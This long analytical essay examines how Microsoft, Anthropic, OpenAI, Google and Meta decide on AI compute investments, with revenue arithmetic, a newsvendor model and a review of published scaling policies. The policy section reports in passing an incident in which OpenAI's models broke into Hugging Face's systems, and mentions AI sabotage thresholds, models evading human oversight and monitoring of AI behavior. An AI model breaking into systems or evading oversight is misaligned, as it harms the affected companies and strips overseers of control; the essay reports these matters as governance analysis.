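These emails are more consistent with Microsoft investing for expected revenue than out of fear of a rival. But they mainly show how Altman pitched the deal, because someone asking for $2 billion naturally talks about the investor's profits. GPT-3 must have influenced Microsoft too, since it was the partnership's first major product, but the published emails don't show how much.

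### The comparison with IBM

By 2022 Nadella was worried about OpenAI itself. In April, as Microsoft prepared to invest up to $10 billion more, he wrote that he didn't want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft, according to GeekWire. In the 1980s IBM had relied on Microsoft, then little known, for its personal computers' operating system. The contract let Microsoft keep the rights to the software and sell it to other computer makers, and Microsoft went on to dominate the market.

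The email expresses fear, but it is also good evidence that Nadella now believed in OpenAI's technology, since an executive would hardly make this comparison about a startup he expected to fail. In another email, he complained that Microsoft was only a thin layer on top of Nvidia, the chipmaker, and that OpenAI held all the intellectual property. He thought it made no sense to spend so much without Microsoft controlling its own future.

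This could have been an argument for developing AI in-house, as Gates had wanted in 2019. But Nadella called the decision to invest a "one-way door". Microsoft could not build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, so it had to take scarce computing power away from its own AI teams. Each year it did this, those teams probably had less chance of catching up, and leaving OpenAI became harder. By 2022, developing AI in-house was less attractive partly because Microsoft had decided against it in 2019.

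Nadella responded by investing on better terms. The 2023 agreement gave Microsoft wider access to OpenAI's technology, exclusive rights to sell it and the right to place 20 engineers inside OpenAI during the first three years, as Luciano-Adams (2026) reported in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*. These terms were meant to keep Microsoft from repeating IBM's mistake of not securing the rights to software it depended on.

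### The $100 million target

Microsoft apparently wanted evidence that customers would pay for OpenAI's models. Mira Murati, then an OpenAI vice president, wrote in her 2022 notes that the goal people mentioned most inside the company was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott had said OpenAI needed to reach that target to justify Microsoft's next investment, of up to $10 billion. Murati confirmed in her testimony that Altman had linked the target to Microsoft's continued funding. OpenAI hired more salespeople and expanded its products for businesses.

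This account comes from Murati's notes on what Altman said Microsoft's executives had told him. Altman may have stressed the target to get his staff to work harder on sales. But Murati wrote the notes at the time, and OpenAI acted as if the target mattered.

The $100 million sales target was only 1% of the possible investment, so it makes more sense as a test of demand than as a way to pay Microsoft back. Reaching it would have shown that customers thought the tasks a model could do were worth paying for, which a high benchmark score could not show. If Altman's account was accurate, Microsoft was already convinced enough by the technology to consider investing $10 billion, but wanted commercial evidence before it paid.

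### The $10 billion of January 2023

Microsoft began negotiating its $10 billion investment in OpenAI in the summer of 2022, months before the release of ChatGPT, which people often connect with the deal. In September, Gates, who in 2019 had preferred that Microsoft do the work in-house, saw GPT-4 pass his biology test. ChatGPT came out at the end of November and reached 100 million users within two months. Microsoft made the investment in late January 2023.

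ChatGPT therefore can't have prompted the talks, though it may have removed doubts or affected the final terms. The GPT-4 demonstration came early enough to influence most of the negotiations, but the 2022 emails that reporters have quoted are about dependence and control rather than what the models could do. Shortly before the deal, Nadella texted Altman to ask when OpenAI would start charging for ChatGPT and said sooner was best. The evidence for this round most directly supports expected revenue and fear of dependence as motives. It supports technical results indirectly, because Nadella would not have worried about depending on a technology he thought was weak.

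In January 2023 Microsoft's directors also received a memo from Brad Smith, the company's president, giving a possible return of $92 billion on its total investment of $13 billion. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) described this as a target. Under the contract, the amount would rise by 20% a year from 2025 until Microsoft had received it, reaching about $191 billion after four years.

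The $92 billion was closer to a maximum than a forecast, because Microsoft could collect it only if OpenAI made enormous profits. When Musk's lawyer remarked that it was "not bad", Nadella replied that the lawyer should also write down "zero" or "negative". If the only possible outcomes were $92 billion and nothing, Microsoft would break even on average with a 14% chance of success, ignoring the years of waiting and any spending beyond the $13 billion. An executive could therefore reasonably approve the deal while thinking it would probably fail.

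### Judging the bet afterwards

Microsoft's spending on OpenAI went far beyond the $13 billion. Michael Wetter, Microsoft's head of corporate development, testified that the company's total spending related to OpenAI, including data centers and hosting, would exceed $100 billion by June 2026. He put direct revenue from the partnership at about $9.5 billion through March 2025. The Information reported a broader revenue figure of more than $30 billion for 2023 to 2025, which included server rentals and sales of Microsoft's Copilot assistant.

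Microsoft's stake in OpenAI has made up for this on paper. TechCentral.ie's *Nadella to testify on role in OpenAI's founding* (2026) valued it at $228 billion, about 17 times what Microsoft had invested. Hood had expected Azure revenue to matter more than the return on the investment. So far it hasn't, but she was comparing it with a capped return, and a later agreement removed the cap. OpenAI has also promised to spend $250 billion on Azure, so she may still turn out to be right that most of the revenue would come from the cloud business.

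Nadella told the jury that Microsoft had taken a risk nobody else would. That isn't literally true, because Hoffman was already investing, but Microsoft supplied 85% of the money under the 2019 partnership agreement. If its share was the full $1 billion, the other investors had put in less than $200 million combined, so none of them was taking a risk of that size.

When Microsoft refused OpenAI in 2018, OpenAI was asking for cheap computing and offering little that Microsoft could keep. By waiting, Microsoft got a license, exclusive cloud rights and a share of the profits. The refusal was more reasonable than it looks in hindsight, but Microsoft was also lucky, because OpenAI had gone to Google in the meantime and Google could have made a similar offer first.

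## Signing compute contracts before the models exist

A company that orders computing power for 2028 is paying for models that nobody has trained yet, whereas Microsoft's leaders could see GPT-4 working before they paid their $10 billion. To decide how much to order, a company's executives forecast what future models will be able to do and when, estimate how much customers will pay for that, and allow a year or two for construction. Suppliers want fixed payments in return for building, so the company owes the money even if the forecasts were wrong.

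### Amodei's arithmetic

Dario Amodei went through this reasoning in his February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Anthropic's revenue was about $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and $9 billion to $10 billion in 2025. At the start of 2026, its annualized revenue (what it would earn in a year at its current pace) was about $10 billion. Amodei had to decide how much compute Anthropic should have at the end of 2027.

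If revenue kept growing tenfold a year, it would reach $1 trillion by then, and Anthropic could order $1 trillion of compute a year, or $5 trillion over five years. The table compares that case with two less favorable ones.

| Growth from $10 billion | Revenue, end of 2026 | Revenue, end of 2027 | Gap on a $1 trillion annual bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | $100 billion | $1 trillion | None |
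| Fivefold a year | $50 billion | $250 billion | $750 billion |
| Tenfold, but a year late | $10 billion | $100 billion | $900 billion |

Even fivefold growth, to $250 billion of revenue, would bankrupt Anthropic with this order. Amodei went further and said that "no hedge on earth" could save the company if revenue reached only $800 billion. His toy model of the industry leaves more room for error. In it, $100 billion of compute supports $150 billion of revenue, so $1 trillion of revenue needs only about $667 billion of compute. A company that bought that much and earned $800 billion would have $133 billion left for its other costs. If it earned $250 billion, it would be $417 billion short of its compute bill. Fivefold growth therefore leads to bankruptcy on either set of numbers, but the $800 billion claim assumes that the company spends all its expected revenue on compute.

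Amodei said Anthropic had bought enough compute to serve "pretty strong upside worlds", but not enough for tenfold growth. Revenue then grew faster than the tenfold pace. Rijo gives third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, an annual rate of about $68 billion. On a path to tenfold growth from $10 billion, the annual rate would have been about $42 billion in the middle of that quarter.

Growth has since slowed. Revenue rose 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026). The third-quarter rate works out to about 4.6-fold growth a year, slightly less than in Amodei's fivefold case. If that rate continued, annualized revenue would reach about $560 billion at the end of 2027, compared with about $230 billion at 25% a quarter. Anthropic has to order most of its capacity for that date before it can know which figure is closer.

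### Why revenue is harder to predict than the technology

Amodei put the chance of what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90%. He means AI that matches Nobel Prize winners intellectually and can do any work people do on a computer. His hunch, at about even odds, was that it would take only one to three years. This part of his argument relies most on model results. He said that reinforcement learning was producing the same steady gains from more compute that pretraining does, on a wide variety of tasks, though he published no curves. His main technical doubt was about work that is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

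Amodei was much less sure how long customers would take to pay for such a system. He thought trillions of dollars in revenue might follow within one or two years. He could imagine it taking five, but was skeptical. Large companies have to put new software through legal, security and compliance reviews, then make it available to thousands of employees. Even Claude Code, Anthropic's easily installed programming tool, reached individual developers and startups many months before it reached big firms in other industries. Medicine could be slower still, because even if an AI discovered a drug quickly, somebody would have to manufacture it and get it approved. Amodei pointed out that COVID vaccines took about a year and a half to reach everyone.

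Patel found this hard to reconcile with Amodei's confidence in the technology. He said that if he had a real country of geniuses, he would happily buy $5 trillion of compute to run it. If JPMorgan or Moderna didn't want to hire the geniuses, the geniuses could start their own companies, or the AI company could put them to work on AI research. Patel also thought that people use slow adoption as an excuse when a model isn't good enough, since an AI can read a company's files in minutes and a firm that likes one copy can hire a thousand more. Firms already pay people about $50 trillion a year in wages, although people are much harder to recruit and train. Patel concluded that Amodei's purchases were also consistent with believing that trillions in revenue were ten years away.

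Amodei answered that being a year late would be fatal, which is a good reply to part of the objection. A buyer can be 90% sure that a technology will work and still refuse a contract that would destroy the company in the other 10% of cases, or if the technology works but the revenue comes late. A modest order is therefore weak evidence that the buyer doubts the technology.

The reply works less well for AI research, because a company can use its own models without a customer's approval. In that case, Amodei said, extra compute has diminishing returns, and he asked whether $1 trillion a year would gain much more than $300 billion. Patel said it would if a competitor was buying a trillion, and Amodei replied that the competitor might go bankrupt first. The disagreement largely depends on what the extra $700 billion would achieve, and neither of them had figures for that.

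Amodei also argued that the industry as a whole was already buying what Patel thought his beliefs required. He estimated that the industry was adding 10 to 15 gigawatts in 2026 and roughly tripling that each year, which would give about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt a year, that capacity would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year. But no single company would owe all of it, so these totals don't show whether Anthropic's own order matched Amodei's beliefs.

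### The newsvendor rule

The newsvendor problem is a standard economic model for orders placed before demand is known. The figures in this part are illustrative, and there is no evidence that Anthropic uses this model.

A newspaper seller orders papers each morning without knowing how many people will want one. Each paper costs c and sells for p, and unsold papers are worthless. One more paper costs c for certain, but earns p only if demand exceeds the number already ordered. The seller should keep adding papers as long as p times the chance of selling the next one is greater than c. That means stopping where

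P(demand ≤ order) = (p − c)/p

The right-hand side gives the percentile of demand to plan for. On Amodei's stylized figures, $1 of inference compute brings in $3 of revenue, so the percentile is (3 − 1)/3, or the 67th. A company should then order enough compute to meet demand in two-thirds of the outcomes it thinks possible. If it reserves half its compute for training, it has to buy $2 of compute for every $3 of revenue, and the percentile falls to (3 − 2)/3, or the 33rd.

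The lower figure assumes that the training budget grows in proportion to sales. If the company sets the training budget separately, an extra dollar of inference compute still costs $1 and earns $3, and the rule for customer capacity goes back to the 67th percentile. Amodei's description fits neither version perfectly, because customer demand determines how much compute is left for training.

To turn percentiles into dollars, suppose executives think revenue at the end of 2027 is equally likely to be above or below $250 billion, with a one-in-ten chance of exceeding $1 trillion and a one-in-ten chance of falling short of $62 billion. If the possible values follow a lognormal distribution, a common choice for quantities that grow by multiplication, the rule gives these orders:

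| Assumption | Percentile | Revenue the company can serve | Annual compute order |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compute serves customers | 67th | $398 billion | $133 billion |
| Half is for training | 33rd | $157 billion | $105 billion |
| Half is for training, and research can use spare capacity | 40th | $190 billion | $127 billion |
| Half is for training, and the company must be able to pay at the 10th percentile | Set by the bill | $94 billion | $62 billion |

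In the third row, unsold inference capacity has some value. If researchers get 50 cents of benefit from each spare dollar of compute, the denominator becomes p minus 0.50, so the answer is (3 − 2)/2.50, or the 40th percentile. AI companies can always find experiments to run, which is a reason to order more than the newspaper seller would. But the benefit shrinks as spare capacity grows. Amodei told Patel that increasing training compute from $50 billion to $70 billion, a factor of 1.4, makes only a small difference to the model. On the earlier illustrative loss curve with an exponent of −0.05, that factor lowers the loss by less than 0.01.

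A company can also rent out capacity it doesn't need. SpaceX trains its Grok models in its Colossus data centers and sells some of the capacity to others, including Anthropic, according to the share-sale filing quoted by Willison. Renting out capacity works well when chips are scarce. But if demand for AI disappointed across the industry, many companies would have spare chips to rent out and the price would fall, so a company might earn little from its spare capacity when it most needed the money.

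The risk of bankruptcy is a reason to order less compute than the basic rule suggests. The rule treats a $100 billion loss as exactly cancelling a $100 billion gain, but a bankrupt company also loses every later opportunity. According to EconoTimes, Amodei told the DealBook Summit in December 2025 that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile, so that it can still pay its bills. A company that plans this way can buy more compute than that scenario requires. In the last row of the table, revenue at the 10th percentile is $62 billion, so the company can afford a $62 billion compute bill, and that much compute would support $94 billion of revenue if demand turned out higher. This fits Amodei's remark to Patel that good margins are the buffer between buying too much and buying too little.

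Being able to buy compute later also reduces how much a company should order in advance. Suppose short-term compute costs $1.50 for capacity that costs $1 under a long contract. A company that runs short then pays 50 cents extra instead of losing the sale, so the rule sets the order at (1.50 − 1)/1.50, or the 33rd percentile of forecast demand, even with no compute reserved for training. Executives can rely on this only if they expect suppliers to have spare chips.

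Anthropic's accounts can be roughly compared with the toy model. AdValorem reported that Anthropic's compute gross margin, the share of revenue left after paying for compute, fell from 52% in the second quarter to 42% in the third. That margin is (p − c)/p with revenue and cost averaged over all the company's compute, so on a simple reading it corresponds to the 52nd percentile and then the 42nd. But the third-quarter average includes expensive short-term capacity, and executives can't tell from an average what their next dollar of compute will earn.

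Amodei's even split between training and inference also differs from Anthropic's recent accounts. Kahn's figures for the first half of 2026 are $2.4 billion for serving customers and $9.7 billion for research, which would make serving customers a fifth of the total. Other published figures imply a first-half compute bill of about $9 billion, so the research figure may include costs other than compute. Serving customers would still be just over a quarter of that smaller bill. Each dollar spent on inference brought in nearly $7 of revenue, more than twice the return in the toy model, and this revenue paid for a much larger research program.

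### Anthropic's revenue and obligations

Anthropic filed its registration statement on October 26, 2026, with accounts up to June. It added the third quarter a week later.

| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure cost | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | $2.07 | $1.72 |
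| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |

Anthropic attributed the operating loss to short-term compute and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation-matching program. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The much larger net loss, $104 billion over nine months, came mostly from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments, according to a CNBC report quoted in Tsai's *Anthropic S-1* (2026). The net loss is therefore a poor measure of whether the company can pay for compute.

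The second quarter fits Amodei's toy model, in which a company makes a profit if customers use more than it expected. The third quarter fits less well. Anthropic lost money partly because it had bought too little compute in advance and had to buy the rest at high prices, which the model doesn't account for.

Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations total $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes, based on the most recent figures, from an amendment of November 10. Anthropic expects to pay $70.7 billion of this in the 12 months after September 30, 2026. It expects to incur a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030 and nearly all of the rest between 2031 and 2045. After the first 12 months, the average is about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030.

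In February, Patel guessed that Anthropic would be spending about $100 billion a year by 2027 or 2028, and Amodei told him his numbers were too small. Judging by the contracts signed so far, Amodei seems to have been right, though not by much. If compute continued to take 58% of revenue, as it did in the third quarter, a compute bill of $117 billion would correspond to revenue of about $200 billion, three times the current rate.

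Cancellation terms vary widely between suppliers. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the minimum payments to the three big cloud companies, and Forlini gives the SpaceX total and the data-center rents.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | How Anthropic can get out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Pays the difference if it spends less |
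| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to fix it; otherwise pays the difference |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | If Microsoft breaches the contract, or for capacity it has not delivered |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Through 2029 | 90 days' notice, at least for the deals signed in May 2026 |
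| Partners building Anthropic's own data centers | $125.2 billion in rent, before interest | Five-year leases | Terms vary |

If the later SpaceX deals have the same notice period as the first, SpaceX accounts for more than half of the $213.8 billion that was terminable or conditional in early November. The remaining roughly $680 billion is firm. If Anthropic delays a model, as it did in November 2026, it still owes its minimum payments.

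Anthropic's customers had committed to far less by June 2026, about $10.8 billion of future services, according to Kahn. In the filing, Anthropic warned investors that "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to pay for its commitments, and that it expected revenue growth to slow. It is trying to persuade large customers to sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments in return for lower prices, which would shift some of the risk to them.

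By Sean's count, Anthropic had $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of September and another $14.8 billion of unused credit. In November, it sold about 956 million new shares at $83 each, which raised $79.4 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) gives a figure of $81.3 billion, which includes money that went to existing owners who sold shares. The cash and investments plus the money Anthropic raised come to about $211 billion, three times the payments due in the first 12 months and nearly half of all the costs it expects to incur by the end of 2030. Anthropic could therefore survive a bad year or two, but it couldn't pay for the whole program without much more revenue.

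Suppliers have their own reasons to accept these contracts. Global Data Center Hub points out that other companies carry the capacity on their balance sheets, and that Anthropic's promise to pay lets them finance it. Broadcom may provide up to $42 billion of financing, Google $20 billion and Amazon $15 billion, according to Forlini. Google, Amazon and Microsoft also own stakes in Anthropic, buy its models and compete with it. One of them may agree to a large contract because it believes Anthropic's revenue forecast, or simply because it wants to sell more cloud computing and raise the value of its stake.

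### Why the published totals differ

The October filing left the total blank, so journalists and bloggers added up the individual contracts. Their totals differed widely because they counted different things.

| Source | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Kahn, cloud contracts only | At least $475 billion | Purchases from cloud suppliers |
| Forlini | $542–567 billion | $417 billion of deals starting in 2026 or 2027, plus $125–150 billion of capacity starting between 2028 and 2031 |
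| Kahn, with leases | Up to $750 billion | Cloud purchases and chip leases |
| Mowshowitz | About $800 billion | A round estimate of all compute commitments |
| Amendment of November 2 | $895.4 billion | Purchases and leases, including those signed after September 30 |
| Amendment of November 10 | $900.9 billion | The same categories, updated |

Some simple sums help check these totals against each other. Kahn says that four suppliers account for $389.9 billion of the cloud purchases. That is exactly the total of the contracts with Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX plus the $114.5 billion that Anthropic owed Google in October. A week later, the commitment to Google had grown by $6.8 billion. Adding the $321.4 billion of leases that had not started by June 30 to Kahn's $475 billion gives $796 billion, which may be how Mowshowitz reached his estimate of roughly $800 billion.

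Forlini's total is smaller than the official one, even though it includes the estimated $125 billion to $150 billion for Google's own AI chips. Anthropic's official table excludes that amount because the contract doesn't fix a dollar figure. By November, the estimate for all such arrangements was $150 billion to $175 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Adding it to the latest official total gives about $1.05 trillion to $1.08 trillion. Forlini also dates the $417 billion of deals to December 31, 2025, which is probably the date of a set of accounts, since Anthropic signed its big contracts with Google, Amazon and SpaceX in 2026.

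The contract dates also help in judging what persuaded Anthropic to buy. When Amodei told Patel in February that Anthropic was spending somewhat less than some rivals, it had signed the Microsoft contract but not the other three. It signed with Google in March, Amazon in April and SpaceX from May onward. Annualized revenue rose from about $10 billion at the start of the year to $19 billion on average in the first quarter and $46 billion in the second. This supports the idea that purchases follow revenue. But staff were also using Mythos Preview by March, and a model that strong could have made executives more willing to sign. The two explanations are hard to separate because better models and higher revenue arrived together.

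Anthropic made the same connection in its filing, attributing its revenue growth to new models and products that led customers to use more. It said it needed compute for research, customer demand and its own use of Claude. Poor model quality can also reduce revenue. Mowshowitz blamed the slower third quarter partly on customers' dislike of several Claude models and on a strong rival, OpenAI's Astra. If he is right, model results affect how much compute a company can afford, but mostly after customers have tried the models and changed what they spend.

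### OpenAI's case for buying more

OpenAI's published figures are plans, so they don't compare directly with Anthropic's contracts. In November 2025, Sam Altman said the company was looking at commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. The figure fell to $600 billion in February 2026, but much of that apparent cut came from counting only the years to 2030. In July it rose to $856 billion. The best-known contract behind these totals is with Microsoft's Azure.

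Greg Brockman argues for buying more compute because he thinks potential demand far exceeds any supply in sight. In September 2025 he told CNBC that every person should ideally have a dedicated AI chip, which would take about 10 billion chips. His 2026 estimates of how many people use agents and ChatGPT imply that the number of agent users would grow at least fiftyfold if the rest of ChatGPT's users switched to agents.

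These are estimates of how much AI people could use, but OpenAI has to pay its suppliers from what people will buy. Most ChatGPT users pay nothing. By the newsvendor rule, a company should order extra compute only if it expects each additional dollar of it to earn more than a dollar. OpenAI's 2025 accounts show total costs of about $34 billion and revenue of $13 billion, so on average a dollar of cost brought in less than a dollar of revenue. Those costs include research and many other expenses besides compute, so an extra dollar spent on inference may well have been profitable. But Brockman's case depends on future models or products earning much more than current ones.

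Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, offered better evidence in January 2026. She reported that the company's compute had grown from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, while annualized revenue had grown from $2 billion to $6 billion and then to more than $20 billion. She argued that more compute would have brought in customers and revenue faster. But higher revenue also helps a company buy compute, and better models could have driven the growth in both. OpenAI turned away ChatGPT users in early 2023 because it had no capacity, which is more convincing evidence that it lost sales for lack of chips.

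Brockman reasons more directly from model results than Amodei does. The physics result that persuaded Brockman to "double down" could justify confidence in the GPT models, but OpenAI could not use it to decide whether to spend $600 billion or $856 billion.

### Underinvesting and overinvesting at Google and Meta

Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent Alphabet, told investors in July 2024 that the risk of underinvesting in AI was "dramatically greater" than the risk of overinvesting. He said the infrastructure would last for years and that Google could use it across its other businesses if AI demand fell short. In newsvendor terms, Google's excess capacity keeps much of its value because it can serve search, YouTube or cloud customers, although chips designed for AI are less flexible than buildings and power connections.

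Mark Zuckerberg made a similar argument in September 2025. He said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he saw more risk in building too slowly. If superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was possible in three years and Meta had planned for five, he said, the company would be badly placed for the most important technology in history. The next month he told investors that Meta would use any extra compute in its advertising and apps business, which could always use more. In the worst case, he said, Meta would stop building until it was using the capacity it already had.

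Alphabet and Meta can absorb larger losses from buying too much compute than Anthropic can. In early 2026, Alphabet forecast capital spending of $175 billion to $185 billion for the year, and Meta forecast $115 billion to $135 billion. Both earn large profits from advertising, so a data center that sits idle for a year would hurt them but not bankrupt them. Amodei could agree with Pichai and Zuckerberg about the consequences of having too little compute and still be right to order less, because Anthropic has no comparable business to cover its losses.

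Pichai and Zuckerberg's argument can justify almost any amount of spending, because they compared the risks of overinvesting and underinvesting without giving probabilities. A company that always considers underinvesting worse will never have a reason to stop investing more. Zuckerberg's version also depends on when superintelligence arrives, and he cited no test result suggesting it would take three years rather than five. Meta's clearest result from its own models in 2025 was the disappointing Llama 4, and the company raised its spending forecast within weeks of releasing it.

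## What published scaling policies require of executives

Executives order computing power years before anyone can test the models that will run on it. Scaling policies apply later, once a model exists or is in training, and they are the main written rules that could stop a company from using its chips as planned. They set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger new safeguards or decisions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published detailed policies that cover what a company does with a model, but none of them makes buying compute depend on a test result.

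### The thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8 and was still listed as current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on December 2. It has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the first if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It crosses the second if it could replace the world-leading specialists, perhaps a few hundred people, whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new kind of weapon. Another threshold covers AI systems with enough access and independence to plausibly commit sabotage that leads to a later catastrophe.

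The last threshold concerns AI that automates research, and Anthropic currently tests for this only in AI research. A model could cross it by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress becomes twice as fast, probably because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much compute and three times as much efficiency, a ninefold gain. At twice the speed, one year would bring two years' normal progress, an 81-fold gain.

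OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if it could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, and Critical if it could open up new ones. According to The Decoder, OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. A serious danger that nobody knows how to measure therefore gets no threshold.

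Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it also set lower "alert thresholds" on its tests to give itself time to prepare before a model became dangerous.

### From a test result to a decision

The table compares the three decision chains. Google may have revised its framework since September 2025, and OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its own.

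| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts a review | The calendar (every three to six months) or a much riskier model | Signs of a High or Critical ability | A test result at an alert threshold |
| Who writes the report | Staff experts | Staff | Staff |
| Who advises | Other staff and usually outside experts | An internal Safety Advisory Group | Internal safety specialists |
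| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or someone the chief executive names | Internal governance councils |
| The board's part | Hears afterwards, but must approve some reports | A committee oversees, and the board can reverse decisions | No vote required |
| What must follow | A published risk assessment and planned safeguards | Safeguards before release, and during development at Critical | An approved safety argument before general release |

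A company may have to change little when it reaches a threshold, as Anthropic's recent finding on automated research shows. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold for automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based this finding on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had published an assessment of its newest model, Mythos 5.2, which concluded with some uncertainty that the model had not crossed the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy lets Anthropic count an expected doubling as well as an observed one.

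The policy then requires Anthropic to fund ambitious security research, log all critical AI development, have AI search the logs for suspicious behavior, and systematically test Claude's tendencies. Its own testers must also become better at finding ways around its safeguards than the outsiders who earn bounties from it for the same work. None of this requires Anthropic to stop training or use fewer chips.

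Anthropic must also get an outside review when a risk report covers a model that crosses this threshold and the public version omits important information. But that rule applies to individual models, and Anthropic had just concluded that Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed the threshold. On a literal reading, the company can declare the threshold met without triggering the review. Anthropic told investors it was still "evaluating the implications", and Zinner found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page.

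For an ordinary risk report, Anthropic's experts write a draft and colleagues criticize it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about development and release. They send their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which will elect most of the directors. The board and the trust have to approve the report only if a major part of the case for going ahead is "marginal risk", the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models are already dangerous.

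The clearest example from OpenAI is Astra. On August 18, 2026, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed early evidence that the model might be Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's 2025 framework required it to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards adequate for that level. OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. But it was also responding to an incident in which its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so the framework may not have been the main reason.

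Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that more tests had confirmed the result. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI made it the first model with a Critical rating and planned to release it with stronger safeguards. OpenAI was therefore working out what the Critical level required just as a valuable product reached it. Rules written in advance would have been more convincing, because nobody could have suspected OpenAI of fitting them to Astra.

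Accounts also differ on who now prepares this evidence at OpenAI. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), an article in The Next Web, recounts a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI broke up the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this and says the team remains.

### Release, internal use, training and purchases

The rules are strictest for releasing a model to the public. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a model rated High, and Google DeepMind requires a governance council to accept the safety argument. Anthropic promises to keep its protections against weapons misuse at least as strong as they are now. These protections include classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic must also publish a risk analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed.

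Internal use has weaker rules, although companies use their strongest models to build the next ones. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model its staff are using could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier models. Staff can therefore use the model for weeks before anyone outside the company reads about its risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes how the company reviews models before internal use, but the policy doesn't require the trust or an outside reviewer to agree before staff start using one.

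OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for complying with California and European Union law, applies the company's risk assessments to released models, and to internal models in some cases where they might get around human oversight. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as going beyond current legal requirements. OpenAI can therefore rewrite its strictest rules for internal use on its own.

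Companies once made their strongest promises about further training. Anthropic now promises to delay development only in certain competitive situations. OpenAI's 2025 framework required the company to halt development at the Critical level until it had defined suitable safeguards. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 similarly called for Meta to stop developing a model that could uniquely enable a catastrophe if the company couldn't reduce the danger, and to withhold a model at the next level down.

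Published scaling policies don't make purchases of computing power depend on test results. Anthropic's comes closest, because the Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy. Its example is a partnership to distribute models, but the officer could presumably object to a contract for chips as well. The officer also has to make sure safety work has enough resources. However, no threshold requires Anthropic to cancel, reduce or postpone an order, and the company doesn't have to run an evaluation before placing one.

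Safety findings can still affect spending indirectly, and they may increase it. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to compute use, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). If that figure applied to an entire $1 billion training run, monitoring would cost another $200 million. A company that monitored every run this way would need more chips or have to train less.

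Contracts signed earlier also make a later halt more expensive. The payments Anthropic expects to make in the year after September 2026 average about $1.4 billion a week. It wouldn't lose that whole amount during a halt, because it could use the chips for customers or other research.

### Anthropic's promise to stop

In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise to pause development and release if it could not put the right protections in place before its models reached the next danger level. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, traces the promise to the first version of the policy, in 2023. The summary of Anthropic's previous policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), describes a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

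The 2026 policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. For automated research, Anthropic recommends that a company make a strong argument that even hackers backed by the most capable states couldn't steal its models and cause a catastrophe. Insiders, including the chief executive, should also be unable to get around the rules on how the company uses its models. Anthropic will try to move the industry toward these standards, but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

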